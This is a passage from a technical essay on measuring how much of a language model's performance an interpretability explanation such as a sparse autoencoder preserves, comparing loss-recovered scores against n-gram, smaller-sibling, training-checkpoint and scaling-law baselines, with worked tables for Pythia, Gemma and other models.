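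The essay gives no losses for the example, but published figures for the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, allow a rough check. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports an entropy of 2.89 bits per byte for the Pile's unigram distribution and 2.04 for its bigram distribution. If tokens average 3.5 bytes, multiplying by 3.5 and by ln 2 converts these to about 7.0 and 4.9 nats per token.

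A model with random weights predicts almost uniformly, and a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 nats. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured a loss of 11.04 nats for Pythia-160M after two training steps. The Gated SAE results for Pythia-2.8B imply an original loss of only about 1.9 nats. The table lists these losses and the zero-ablation floor of 27.87 nats from Pythia-2.8B's layer-28 residual stream.

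| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Score, uniform-guess floor | Score, layer-28 zero-ablation floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 10.8 | 0% | 66% |
| Unigram | 7.0 | 43% | 80% |
| Bigram | 4.9 | 66% | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B with layer-28 Gated SAE | 2.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9 | 100% | 100% |

These numbers are approximate because they combine losses from different papers, which may have used different samples of text. For any average between 3 and 4 bytes per token, the bigram's score in the last column would stay between 85% and 91%.

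On the scale that starts from a uniform guess, the bigram model gets about two-thirds of the way to Pythia-2.8B. Longer n-grams would get further, but these figures don't show whether they would get "almost all" of the way. The koan's objection is stronger on the zero-ablation scale, where the bigram model scores 88% and a uniform guess, which uses no information about language, scores 66%. The Gated SAE does much better than either, and would still score 79% if the bigram model's loss were the 0% mark.

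Such short contexts do so well because the first few tokens of context are worth the most. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, model the lowest possible loss with n tokens of context, Hₙ, as approaching its limit according to a power law:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT models, and 0.265 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. With the TinyStories value, going from one token of context to eight removes about half of the remaining excess loss. If the power law continued to hold, extending the context to 64 tokens would remove half of what was left. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with n, so they couldn't get these values by counting and estimated them from trained transformers.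 Trained transformers could also serve as a baseline for longer contexts, but at that point the predictor is no longer trivial.

Language models also learn these statistics very early. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* measured Pythia's loss on text generated from unigram and bigram models throughout training. The loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, then rose for a while as the models learned more complicated patterns. A substituted model that only matches a bigram predictor may therefore lack most of what the original learned after its first few hundred steps.

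An n-gram baseline has to be chosen before anyone looks at the model's predictions. Nguyen compared n-gram rules with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories. A single rule, which used the longest context of up to seven tokens found in the training data, agreed with the transformer's top prediction 56.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 78% when Nguyen picked, for each token, the rule from a larger set that most closely matched the transformer's output. Because the rules were picked using that output, the 78% isn't the performance of an independent predictor. Nguyen calls the result a description of the transformer rather than an explanation.

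Refitting is useful for language models too. *Dmitry's Koan* warns that many transformers can easily lower their loss by scaling up their largest logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. A researcher can check for this by multiplying all the logits by one number, chosen on separate text to minimise the loss. The original and substituted models should each get their own multiplier, because refitting only one would favour it. If most of the remaining gap between their losses disappears, substituting the explanation mainly disturbed the model's confidence. If the gap stays about the same, miscalibration of that kind wasn't the problem, and the substituted model probably lost information it needed. Even after refitting, beating a bigram model's loss is an easy test, and smaller neural models provide a harder one.

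## Finding a smaller model with the same loss

Comparing the substituted model with a smaller language model also makes the size of the remaining gap easy to picture. Developers often train one design at several sizes, which differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has a loss of 3.0 nats, an SAE raises it to 3.2, and the 1-billion-parameter model from the same family also has a loss of 3.2. In terms of average loss, inserting the SAE cancels the whole benefit of making the model seven times bigger. Gao and colleagues consider this kind of comparison more natural than a zero-ablation score, although they express theirs in training compute.

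### The exchange over Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs

In early 2024, Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream at each layer. His post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reports that the model's loss without an SAE is about 3.3 nats on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. With one SAE in place, the loss ranged from 3.32 nats at the first layer to 3.57 at the last. Bloom described these results as "pretty good".

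A commenter thought that an increase of 0.3 nats was quite substantial, and recalled that it was roughly the difference in loss on the Pile between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. By that comparison, the worst of the SAEs would raise GPT-2's loss about as much as a sevenfold cut in size. The commenter also noted that this increase came from a single SAE and asked what would happen with all 12 in place at once.

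Someone replied that the comparison was probably about right, but that the losses weren't strictly comparable because GPT-2 and Pythia use different tokenizers and the losses came from different text. A smaller GPT-2 would have solved both problems, but GPT-2 small is already the smallest. The same person suggested putting SAEs into GPT-2 Medium and Large and comparing those with the smaller GPT-2 models. Bloom welcomed the comparison with other models and offered to weaken his claim to say only that the scores were good relative to his team's earlier ones.

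The commenter's rough comparison was more informative than "pretty good", but the objection to it was also correct. A careful comparison requires a smaller model that differs from the original only in size.

### What has to match

The two models should share a tokenizer, because the loss is an average per token. If a model's total loss on a text is 300 nats, its average is 3.0 nats when the tokenizer splits the text into 100 tokens and 2.73 when it splits it into 110. The model predicts the text equally well in both cases, yet the averages differ by as much as GPT-2's loss changes when Bloom's worst SAE is inserted.

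Researchers can quickly catch a tokenizer mismatch by counting each model's predictions on the same text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, all four Pythia models made 17,571 predictions on the test text, while both Gemma 2 models made 18,097. If no sibling model shares the tokenizer, a researcher can divide each model's total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, as long as both models read exactly the same text.

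The models should also have the same training data. A sibling that saw more text, or text closer to the test, has a lower loss than its size alone would give it, which makes the explanation look worse. A sibling that saw less text makes the explanation look better. The *Pythia* models avoid most of these problems. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. They also kept the batch size constant, although researchers usually give small models smaller batches.

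A comparison within the Pythia family should use models trained on the same version of the Pile. Biderman and colleagues trained a second copy of every model on a version without near-duplicates, and the names of these models end in "deduped". That version has only 207 billion tokens, so training covered it about one and a half times.

Matching the text isn't enough if the training methods differ. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind reports in *Gemma 2* (2024) that it trained its 2B and 9B models by distillation. A distilled model learns to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of learning only from the token that actually came next. The team tested the effect on three small models by training each one both ways:

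| Parameters | Perplexity, from scratch | Perplexity, distilled | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 | 0.09 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 | 0.11 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 | 0.13 |

The team rounded the two perplexities to whole numbers, and the last column is the logarithm of their ratio. The distilled 400M model did as well as the 1B model trained from scratch, so distillation lowered perplexity about as much as making the model 2.5 times larger. This is a problem for anyone studying Gemma-2-27B, because the team trained it from scratch but distilled the 9B model, the closest to it in size. An SAE in the 27B model would therefore look worse beside the actual 9B model than beside a 9B model trained from scratch.

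Both losses also have to be measured on the same evaluation text, and losses from different papers rarely are. The Gated SAE results imply a loss of about 1.9 nats for Pythia-2.8B, while Delisle and Tan measured 2.97 nats for the larger Pythia-6.9B on short Wikipedia passages. Comparing these figures would suggest that the smaller model is better by more than a nat. It's safer to run the sibling model on the evaluation text than to look up its loss.

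Loss depends on context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use. Models usually predict better with more text, but an SAE can fail at lengths it wasn't trained on. Another researcher tried to reproduce Bloom's results on OpenWebText and got 6.45 nats with the layer-1 SAE and 4.38 with the layer-7 SAE, where Bloom had reported 3.33 and 3.45. They traced the discrepancy to context length, since Bloom had tested on 128 tokens at a time, as in training, and the other researcher had used longer texts. At 128 tokens their results agreed. The layer-1 SAE therefore adds almost nothing to GPT-2's loss at 128 tokens but roughly 3 nats on the longer texts, so no single smaller model could match it at both lengths.

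### Pythia-6.9B with one SAE

Delisle and Tan tested nine models under the same conditions, including six from the Pythia and Gemma 2 families. They trained an SAE on the output of a middle layer of each model, with four features for every dimension of the activation and at most 64 features active at a time. For Pythia-6.9B, this meant 16,384 features at layer 16 of 32. They then ran each model on 256 sequences, with and without the SAE.

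They also tested an improved design they call bypass. In the middle layers of many models, a few activation dimensions take enormous values at certain tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, this means about 95% of the activations' variance lies along a single direction. On tokens with very large activations, a standard SAE can use nearly all of its 64 features to rebuild that direction. Bypass removes the direction before the activation reaches the SAE and adds it back unchanged afterwards, which requires one extra number per token.

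The paper gives each model's original loss and the increase that each SAE causes. Adding them gives the substituted losses:

| Model | Original loss (nats) | With standard SAE | With bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.958 | 4.038 | 4.032 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 4.716 | 4.715 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 4.112 | 4.100 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 3.298 | 3.287 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 3.205 | 3.180 |
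| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 2.814 | 2.812 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 2.625 | 2.574 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 3.196 | 3.192 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 2.965 | 2.963 |

Inserting the standard SAE in one layer of Pythia-6.9B raises its loss from 2.967 to 3.205 nats. This is about the same as the 3.190 nats of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B, which has a fifth as many parameters.

This would barely show in a conventional loss-recovered score, which would still look good. The paper gives no zero-ablation losses for these models, but the loss from a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary, 10.8 nats, can stand in for the floor. On that scale the SAE scores 97.0%. The real floor may be quite different, but the zero-ablation floors from Pythia-2.8B's residual stream would put the score between 96.8% and 99.0%.

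Gemma-2-9B does much better on this comparison. Adding its SAE raises its loss from 2.884 to 2.965 nats, which is still 0.142 nats below the unmodified Gemma-2-2B's loss of 3.107. With a uniform guess as the floor (12.45 nats for Gemma's vocabulary), it scores 99.2%, only about two points above Pythia-6.9B.

### Using the sibling as the floor

To put this difference into the score itself, a researcher can use the sibling's loss as the floor in the loss-recovered formula. The original model still scores 100%, but 0% now means that the model with the explanation in place predicts no better than its smaller sibling. A negative score means it does worse. Four of the nine models have a smaller sibling in the table:

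| Model with standard SAE | Sibling as floor | Length of scale (nats) | Remaining gap (nats) | Score, uniform floor | Score, sibling floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 0.587 | 0.159 | 97.7% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-160M | 0.763 | 0.108 | 98.6% | 86% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-1.4B | 0.223 | 0.238 | 97.0% | −7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 0.223 | 0.080 | 99.2% | 64% |

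The scales for Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-2-9B happen to be the same length to three decimal places, so the difference between −7% and 64% comes entirely from the SAEs' gaps, one of which is three times as large as the other. The Pythia-160M row is slightly mismatched because Delisle and Tan used the deduplicated version of Pythia-70M and the standard version of the other three models. This probably matters little, since Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication.

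A shorter scale also makes improvements easier to see. The bypass SAE reduces Pythia-6.9B's gap by about 11%, from 0.238 to 0.213 nats. This raises the score from −7% to 5% with the sibling as the floor, but only from 97.0% to 97.3% with the uniform floor, a change that a reader could easily dismiss as noise. In Gemma-2-9B, where the unusual direction accounts for less of the variance, bypass raises the sibling score only from 64% to 65%.

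However, the sibling score also magnifies noise. For Pythia-6.9B, an error of 0.01 nats in the substituted loss moves the sibling score by 4.5 points but the uniform score by only about 0.1.

The choice of sibling matters as much as the choice of ablation did. Pythia-6.9B with its standard SAE scores −7% against Pythia-1.4B, 76% against Pythia-160M and 85% against Pythia-70M, so any report of such a score should name the sibling. Scores are also risky to compare across models when the siblings differ in relative size. Pythia-1.4B scores 86%, but its nearest measured sibling is 14 times smaller, which makes for a much easier baseline than Pythia-6.9B's, which is only about five times smaller.

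### How far the comparison can be trusted

The losses of Pythia-6.9B with its SAE and the unmodified Pythia-1.4B differ by only 0.015 nats, and the paper gives no error bars for them. If the per-token difference in loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, its average over 17,571 predictions has a standard error of about 0.011 nats. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the true standard error is probably larger. Both this result and the bypass version's 0.011-nat lead over Pythia-1.4B are best read as ties. The evidence that the sibling score is near zero is much stronger than the evidence about whether it is positive or negative.

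These losses also come from training each SAE once, with random seed 42. A different seed would give a somewhat different SAE and gap.

The SAEs may be undertrained. Delisle and Tan trained each one on 5 million tokens of WikiText, whereas Bloom used 300 million tokens for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model than Pythia-6.9B. Their training ran for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, so the SAE saw each activation about 16 times, but repeated activations are less useful than new ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that loss recovered came close to its final level only after 25 or 50 million activations. A better-trained SAE might well keep Pythia-6.9B ahead of the smaller Pythia model, so the result is evidence about this SAE and doesn't establish a limit on what SAEs can do at that layer.

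The test text has the opposite bias because it comes from WikiText, which the SAE was also trained on. The gap could be larger on code or conversation. The passages are also short, averaging 69 predictions each, while the Pythia models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Longer text could change both the SAE's gap and the distance between sibling models, and the table doesn't show which would change more.

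The main doubt about the Gemma comparison is that the two models were trained on different amounts of text. Both were distilled, so the comparison doesn't mix distilled and ordinary training, but *Gemma 2* reports that the 9B model trained on 8 trillion tokens and the 2B model on only 2 trillion. With four times as much text, the 2B model would probably have a lower loss, which would make it a harder baseline and lower the 64%. It would have to improve by 0.142 nats to match the 9B model with its SAE. That seems unlikely, because the same paper describes the gains from longer training as only logarithmic in the amount of data, but these figures don't show how much of the lead would remain.

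The same problem affects newer models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the 1B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion, all with distillation. A smaller model in a family like this has also had less training, so a researcher who uses it as a baseline should give both its size and its token count.

### When no sibling has the right loss

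Pythia-6.9B with its SAE happened to land almost exactly on the loss of a sibling. Usually the substituted loss falls between two siblings, and a researcher has to estimate what size of model would match it. Loss tends to fall by similar amounts each time the size is multiplied by a given factor, at least over short ranges, so the estimate should use the logarithm of the size:

$$\ln N^* = \ln N_s + \frac{L_s - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_s - L_l}\,(\ln N_l - \ln N_s)$$

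N\* is the matching size, N_s and L_s are the smaller sibling's size and loss, N_l and L_l are the larger sibling's, and L_sub is the substituted loss. The fraction measures how far L_sub lies from L_s towards L_l.

Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters when measuring a model's size. These are the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and they can make up most of a small model. Pythia-70M has only 19 million parameters outside them.

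Pythia-1.4B, for example, has 1,209 million non-embedding parameters, and its SAE raises its loss from 3.190 to 3.298 nats. The nearest measured losses on either side in the Pythia family are 3.953, from Pythia-160M with 85 million parameters, and 3.190, from the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. The loss with the SAE is 0.655 nats below the smaller model's, which is 0.86 of the 0.763-nat gap between the two models. The larger model has 14.2 times as many parameters, so the estimated equivalent size is 85 million × 14.2^0.86, or about 830 million. By this estimate, Pythia-1.4B with the SAE predicts about as well as a model 69% of its size.

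| Model with standard SAE | Non-embedding parameters | Matching size | Share of original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 85M | 57M | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,209M | 830M | 69% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6,444M | 1,150M | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8,324M | 5,000M | 60% |

Matching sizes are easier to compare than sibling scores because they depend much less on which siblings a researcher tested. Gemma-2-9B has the smallest gap of the four models and the highest score with the uniform floor, but it loses a slightly larger share of its effective size to its SAE than the two smaller Pythia models do. This is because the same difference in nats corresponds to a larger relative difference in size among larger models. Going from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M lowers the loss by 0.59 nats, while going from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B, a slightly bigger step in relative size, lowers it by only 0.22.

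That slowdown also makes the straight-line estimate too high, because the true loss curve lies below a straight line between two models in the same family and reaches the substituted loss at a smaller size. Fitting a flattening curve through the three standard Pythia models gives a matching size of about 690 million for Pythia-1.4B, instead of 830 million. For Pythia-6.9B the two methods nearly agree, at 1,110 million from the curve and 1,150 million from the line, because the substituted loss is so close to a measured one. The fitted curve isn't reliable far from those three models either, since it misses the measured loss of Pythia-70M by almost 0.3 nats. The estimate of 5,000 million for Gemma-2-9B is even rougher, because it uses only two models with different amounts of training.

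Testing another model from the same family is better than refining the curve. Pythia-1B has 806 million non-embedding parameters and is public, so running it on the same 256 sequences would show which estimate is closer, 690 or 830 million. Delisle and Tan tested four of the eight Pythia sizes, and testing the other four would narrow every estimate in that family.

Interpolation also allows a rough check of the comment on Bloom's SAEs. On Delisle and Tan's text, the estimated loss difference between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B is 0.4 to 0.5 nats, somewhat more than the 0.3 the commenter remembered for the Pile. The commenter's figure was the right order of magnitude, but on this text a gap of 0.3 nats would correspond to a smaller drop in model size.

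GPT-2 small has no smaller version, but models from the Pythia family allow a rough comparison. On the same test, the unmodified GPT-2 has the same loss as a Pythia model with about 84 million non-embedding parameters. GPT-2 with its SAE matches one with about 68 million, a reduction of about a fifth. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on different data, but this affects both versions of GPT-2, so some of the effect cancels when they are compared. The difference in tokenizers matters little here, since they produced nearly the same number of predictions (17,558 and 17,571). This SAE is different from any of Bloom's and raises the loss by 0.08 nats, less than most of those do.

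A reference model from another family is still an imperfect match. For Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which are also the smallest models in their families, a better-matched reference is a checkpoint of the same model from partway through training.

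## Finding the training checkpoint with the same loss

A checkpoint saved partway through training has the same size, design, tokenizer and training data as the finished model. Loss usually falls during training, so a researcher can find when the original model had the same loss as the model with the explanation substituted in, and report the percentage of training completed by that point. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) calls this percentage the pretraining compute recovered. A score of 10% means that the model with the explanation substituted in has the same loss as the original had a tenth of the way through training.

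### From a loss to a percentage

The calculation requires the losses of several checkpoints on the same text as the substituted loss. If s\* is the training step at which the original model had the substituted loss and S is the total number of steps, then

$$\text{pretraining compute recovered} = s^* / S$$

Steps can stand in for compute as long as every step processes the same number of tokens. *Reading Without a Reader* gives checkpoint losses for three Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps:

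| Training step | Share of training | Pythia-70M (nats) | Pythia-160M (nats) | Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 4.969 | 4.707 | 4.513 |
| 4,000 | 2.8% | 4.728 | 4.323 | 4.078 |
| 8,000 | 5.6% | 4.595 | 4.121 | 3.842 |
| 16,000 | 11% | 4.497 | 3.984 | 3.645 |
| 32,000 | 22% | 4.444 | 3.905 | 3.557 |
| 64,000 | 45% | 4.433 | 3.861 | 3.475 |
| 143,000 | 100% | 4.464 | 3.904 | 3.381 |

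Delisle and Tan's standard SAE adds 0.176 nats to the loss of Pythia-70M. Adding this to the final loss in the table gives 4.640 nats, which is between the losses at steps 4,000 and 8,000. Interpolating on the logarithm of the step number puts this loss at about step 6,300, or 4% of training. The same SAE recovers 97% of the loss when the baseline is a uniform guess. The 4% is rough because the SAE's added loss and the checkpoint losses were measured on different texts.

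Interpolating between two checkpoints relies heavily on both of them being typical, and some aren't. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a defect in the public Pythia-1B checkpoint from step 116,000, for example. Fitting a curve to many checkpoints is safer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, do this to measure how much of a capability a model loses when they remove one of its modules. They record the original model's loss about 100 times at equal intervals during training and fit

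$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where s is the training step and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the data. Solving for s gives the step that corresponds to any loss ℓ:

$$s = (A/\ell)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

Roland and colleagues then divide by the step at which the fitted curve reaches the original model's final loss, instead of the number of steps the model was trained for. This gives the original model a score of 100%, and errors in the fit partly cancel because they affect both the numerator and the denominator.

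Anyone can make this comparison for a model with public checkpoints. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), each Pythia model has 154 of them, including one every 1,000 steps after the first thousand, so most are 0.7% of the training run apart. Other families are less convenient, such as SmolLM3, which has a checkpoint only about every 94 billion tokens. If a model has no public checkpoints, only its developer can make the comparison.

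### A language model split into 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a 67-million-parameter transformer on part of the Pile, then split its weight matrices into sums of "subcomponents", which are matrices that can each be written as the product of two vectors. The 24 matrices have 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which are in use. A second network gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, should not change the prediction there. On average, 205 subcomponents per token have an importance above 0.

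To test these claims, the team multiplied each subcomponent by a mask between 0 (removed) and 1 (fully present) and measured the resulting model's loss. The table lists results for six ways of setting the masks. The third column is an added comparison whose baseline is a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens, which has a loss of 10.83 nats.

| Strength of each subcomponent | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered, uniform floor | Pretraining compute recovered |
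|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Random, between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Full if its importance is above 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Full if its importance is above 0.1, otherwise removed | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Equal to its importance | 2.99 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Full if its importance is above 0.5, otherwise removed | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

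The conventional scores all fall within four points of each other, while the pretraining compute recovered ranges from 8% to 82%. Using zero ablation as the floor would probably bring the conventional scores even closer together. Bushnaq and colleagues report that zeroing all of the model's weight matrices moves its predictions about 67 nats from the original ones. This is a KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, so it isn't exactly a rise in loss. If zeroing the weights raised the loss by about that much, even the worst row would score 99.5%.

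The tests in these rows check different things. The test with every subcomponent at full strength only checks whether the subcomponents add up to the original weights. They don't add up exactly, because all six tests leave out a small remainder. Adding it back would restore the original model and give 100%, even if the subcomponents were meaningless. The 82% therefore reflects how closely the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and is little evidence that the decomposition explains the model.

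Random masks test the claim that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any typical combination. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 stays on at half strength on average, so the 26.9% doesn't measure how well the 205 important subcomponents work without the others. Keeping only those 205, at full strength, recovers 11.8%.

Raising the threshold to 0.1 barely changes the result, so subcomponents with very low importance contribute little. Setting each subcomponent's strength equal to its importance is the largest reduction that should be harmless according to the method. The 0.5 threshold exceeds that limit because it removes subcomponents with an importance of, say, 0.4, and it has the highest loss.

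These lower scores are credible partly because the team didn't train on the importance-based masks used to measure them. The paper points out that adding those masks to the training objective could easily produce almost perfect reconstruction without capturing any more of the model's computation. So if another method trains on the masks it reports, a much higher score may not mean it explains more.

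None of the rows covers the worst case. When the team searched for the most damaging masks the method allows, the predictions moved 0.83 nats away from the original model's after 20 steps and 25 nats away after 160. If the loss also rose by about 0.83 nats, it would be about 3.5, well above the loss in the 8% row.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider their 8–27% favourable compared with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, because the OpenAI autoencoder replaced activations at only one layer. They warn that the comparison assumes the two models were trained about equally efficiently. Their own model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or roughly 780 per parameter, and the last 73% of that training lowered the loss by only 0.13 nats. When the loss curve is this flat, a small increase in loss corresponds to a large reduction in training compute. This lowers the percentage for their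 decomposition, so the comparison may understate how well it did, but the two percentages are still a weak basis for ranking methods.

### What a hundredth of a nat is worth

In the table above, the loss differs by 0.03 nats between 8.0% and 9.4%, so 0.01 nats corresponds to about half a percentage point. Between 27% and 82%, the same difference corresponds to almost five points on average, and between 82% and 100% it corresponds to 18 points.

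Measurement error therefore matters much more for good explanations than for poor ones. If each substituted loss could be off by 0.01 nats in either direction, interpolating in the table gives a range of about 25% to 30% for the score with random masks, and about 75% to 100% for the score with every subcomponent at full strength. A paper that reports a high percentage should give the losses to at least three decimal places and convert both ends of the error range, because a symmetric error in nats becomes asymmetric in compute.

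### Replacing an MLP with written explanations

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used checkpoints to judge a more ambitious substitution. Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Theirs had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

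A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. Meta's Llama 3 8B used these explanations to estimate how active each feature should be on a given token. Its raw estimates were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match the overall distribution of each feature's real activity. They passed the rescaled estimates to the transcoder's decoder, so the MLP's replacement depended on the written explanations. They also trained an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer and simulated its features in the same way.

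| Change to Pythia-160M | Training data seen by the checkpoint with a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder in place of the MLP | 25% |
| SAE in the residual stream | 10% |
| Transcoder with every feature simulated | 10–15% |
| MLP output set to zeros | about the same as with every feature simulated |

On these prompts, the original model had a loss of 3.19 ± 0.09 nats. The paper plots the increases in loss but doesn't give their values in nats. Its bars show the median absolute change across prompts because a few prompts change enormously. The conventional score uses average gaps instead.

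Simulating every feature did about as well as zeroing the MLP it was meant to explain, so it would score about 0% on a conventional scale with zero ablation as the floor. It scores 10–15% on the compute scale because that scale starts from an untrained model, and most of Pythia-160M was still intact, so the conventional scale is more informative here. When an explanation covers only part of a model, papers should also report the pretraining compute recovered after deleting that part.

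Paulo and Belrose trace the failure to explanations that are too vague about when a feature is inactive. The estimates correctly identified inactive features only about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, this means they wrongly marked about 6,500 as active on each token, when only 32 should be active. Even 99% accuracy would produce about 320 such errors. Rescaling removes many of these errors but also switches off features that should be active. The rewritten model beat the zeroed MLP when the rescaling used the features' true distribution on the test prompts, and they expect rescaling with a larger sample to have a similar effect.

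### When the loss rises during training

In a footnote, Paulo and Belrose add that they couldn't estimate the checkpoint matches more precisely because Pythia-160M's loss on their prompts didn't fall steadily over training. On the text used in *Reading Without a Reader*, Pythia-160M's loss fell from 3.905 nats at step 32,000 to 3.861 at step 64,000, then rose to 3.904 by the end of training. A perfect explanation would have the final model's loss, so it would match a checkpoint about 23% of the way through training as well as the final one.

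The percentage also depends on the denominator. Pythia-70M first reached its final loss of 4.464 nats at around step 25,000. The SAE that recovered 4% of the full training run therefore recovered about 26% of the training needed to reach that loss. Both figures are correct, but a paper has to state which denominator it uses.

The problem seems to be common in small Pythia models. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) measured checkpoints on text from the Pile and found that the loss rose late in training for models of up to 410 million parameters. In the table above, the loss of Pythia-410M falls until the end of training, so the effect may depend on the text. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also found a late rise in the loss of Pythia-14M, but none in a model of the same size with the OLMo design, trained under the same conditions.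 The whole curve is worth plotting before quoting any percentage from it, because if the loss crosses the same value twice, the result is a range.

### Checkpoints with an unfinished learning-rate schedule

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model's weights. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, because large updates make the weights overshoot good values and small ones let them settle. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) writes the loss at step s as

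$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,s^{-\alpha} - f(\eta)$$

The first two terms describe the gradual improvement from more training. The last describes an extra drop in loss from lowering the learning rate η.

A checkpoint from the middle of training hasn't had the full benefit of that drop in learning rate, as the finished model has. Bushnaq and colleagues lowered their model's learning rate to 10% of its peak along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first. By that formula, 8% of the way through training the rate was still about 99% of its peak, and 27% of the way through it was 85%. In a run planned to end at either point, the learning rate would have been low by then, and the loss would have been lower too. Such a planned run would therefore reach the substituted loss with less compute, so the checkpoint comparison makes the explanation look better than it should.

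This effect can be large. *Don't Pay Attention* (2025) trained a language model with the Avey architecture on 10 billion tokens and got a final loss of 3.308 nats with a constant learning rate and 3.218 with a cosine schedule, a difference of 0.09. If a properly finished short run of Bushnaq and colleagues' model also beat the matching checkpoint by 0.09 nats, it would reach 2.84 nats in the time the original took to reach 2.93, which is about 13% of training. The score with random masks would then fall from 27% to 13%. Avey isn't a transformer, so this example illustrates how large the bias could be and shouldn't be used as a correction.

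For a small model, the best check is to train a new copy with a schedule that ends at the matching step. Another option is to use a model whose developers kept the learning rate constant until a final decay phase. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose this schedule partly because they needed to compare checkpoints, and cosine checkpoints have already gone through part of their decay. A researcher can start a short decay from any constant-rate checkpoint and compare the results, counting the extra steps as compute. Using the raw checkpoints directly would make the bias worse, because they have had no decay. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) found that decaying from a checkpoint near a sudden spike in the loss led to a significantly worse result, and recommends starting from a checkpoint before the spike.

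### Checkpoints that are too large for their compute

A checkpoint from 10% of the way through training has used a tenth of the compute on a full-sized model. A developer with only that much compute would normally train a smaller model on more text and get a lower loss. The large model therefore needs more compute to reach a given loss than a well-chosen smaller one, which raises the percentage recovered, as the unfinished learning-rate schedule does.

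The difference can go the other way, though, because real smaller models aren't always well chosen. In the table of Pythia losses, the 410M model passes the 160M model's final loss of 3.904 nats about 5% of the way through its own training. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the 160M model used about 28% as much compute as the 410M model, judging by their non-embedding parameters. An explanation that raised Pythia-410M's loss to 3.904 nats would therefore recover about 5% of its training compute when compared with its own checkpoints, but about 28% when compared with the 160M model. This happens because the 160M model's loss had stopped improving long before its training ended.

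At the 8% mark, Bushnaq and colleagues' model had already trained on about 63 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. It was probably too small for the compute used by that point, and a larger model trained on less text could have done better. For any checkpoint, the model that reaches the same loss with the least compute needs no more than the checkpoint did, so the percentage recovered is an upper limit on that model's share of the original compute. Usually nobody has trained that model, so researchers estimate the compute it would need from a scaling law.

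## Converting the gap into training compute

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. A researcher can also run one backwards, from a loss to an amount of compute, which makes a comparison possible when no sibling or checkpoint has the right loss. The simplest kind uses compute alone:

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-a}$$

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C gets. The constant k sets how much loss compute can remove, and a sets how fast it does so. Solving for C gives

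$$C = \left(\frac{k}{L - E}\right)^{1/a}$$

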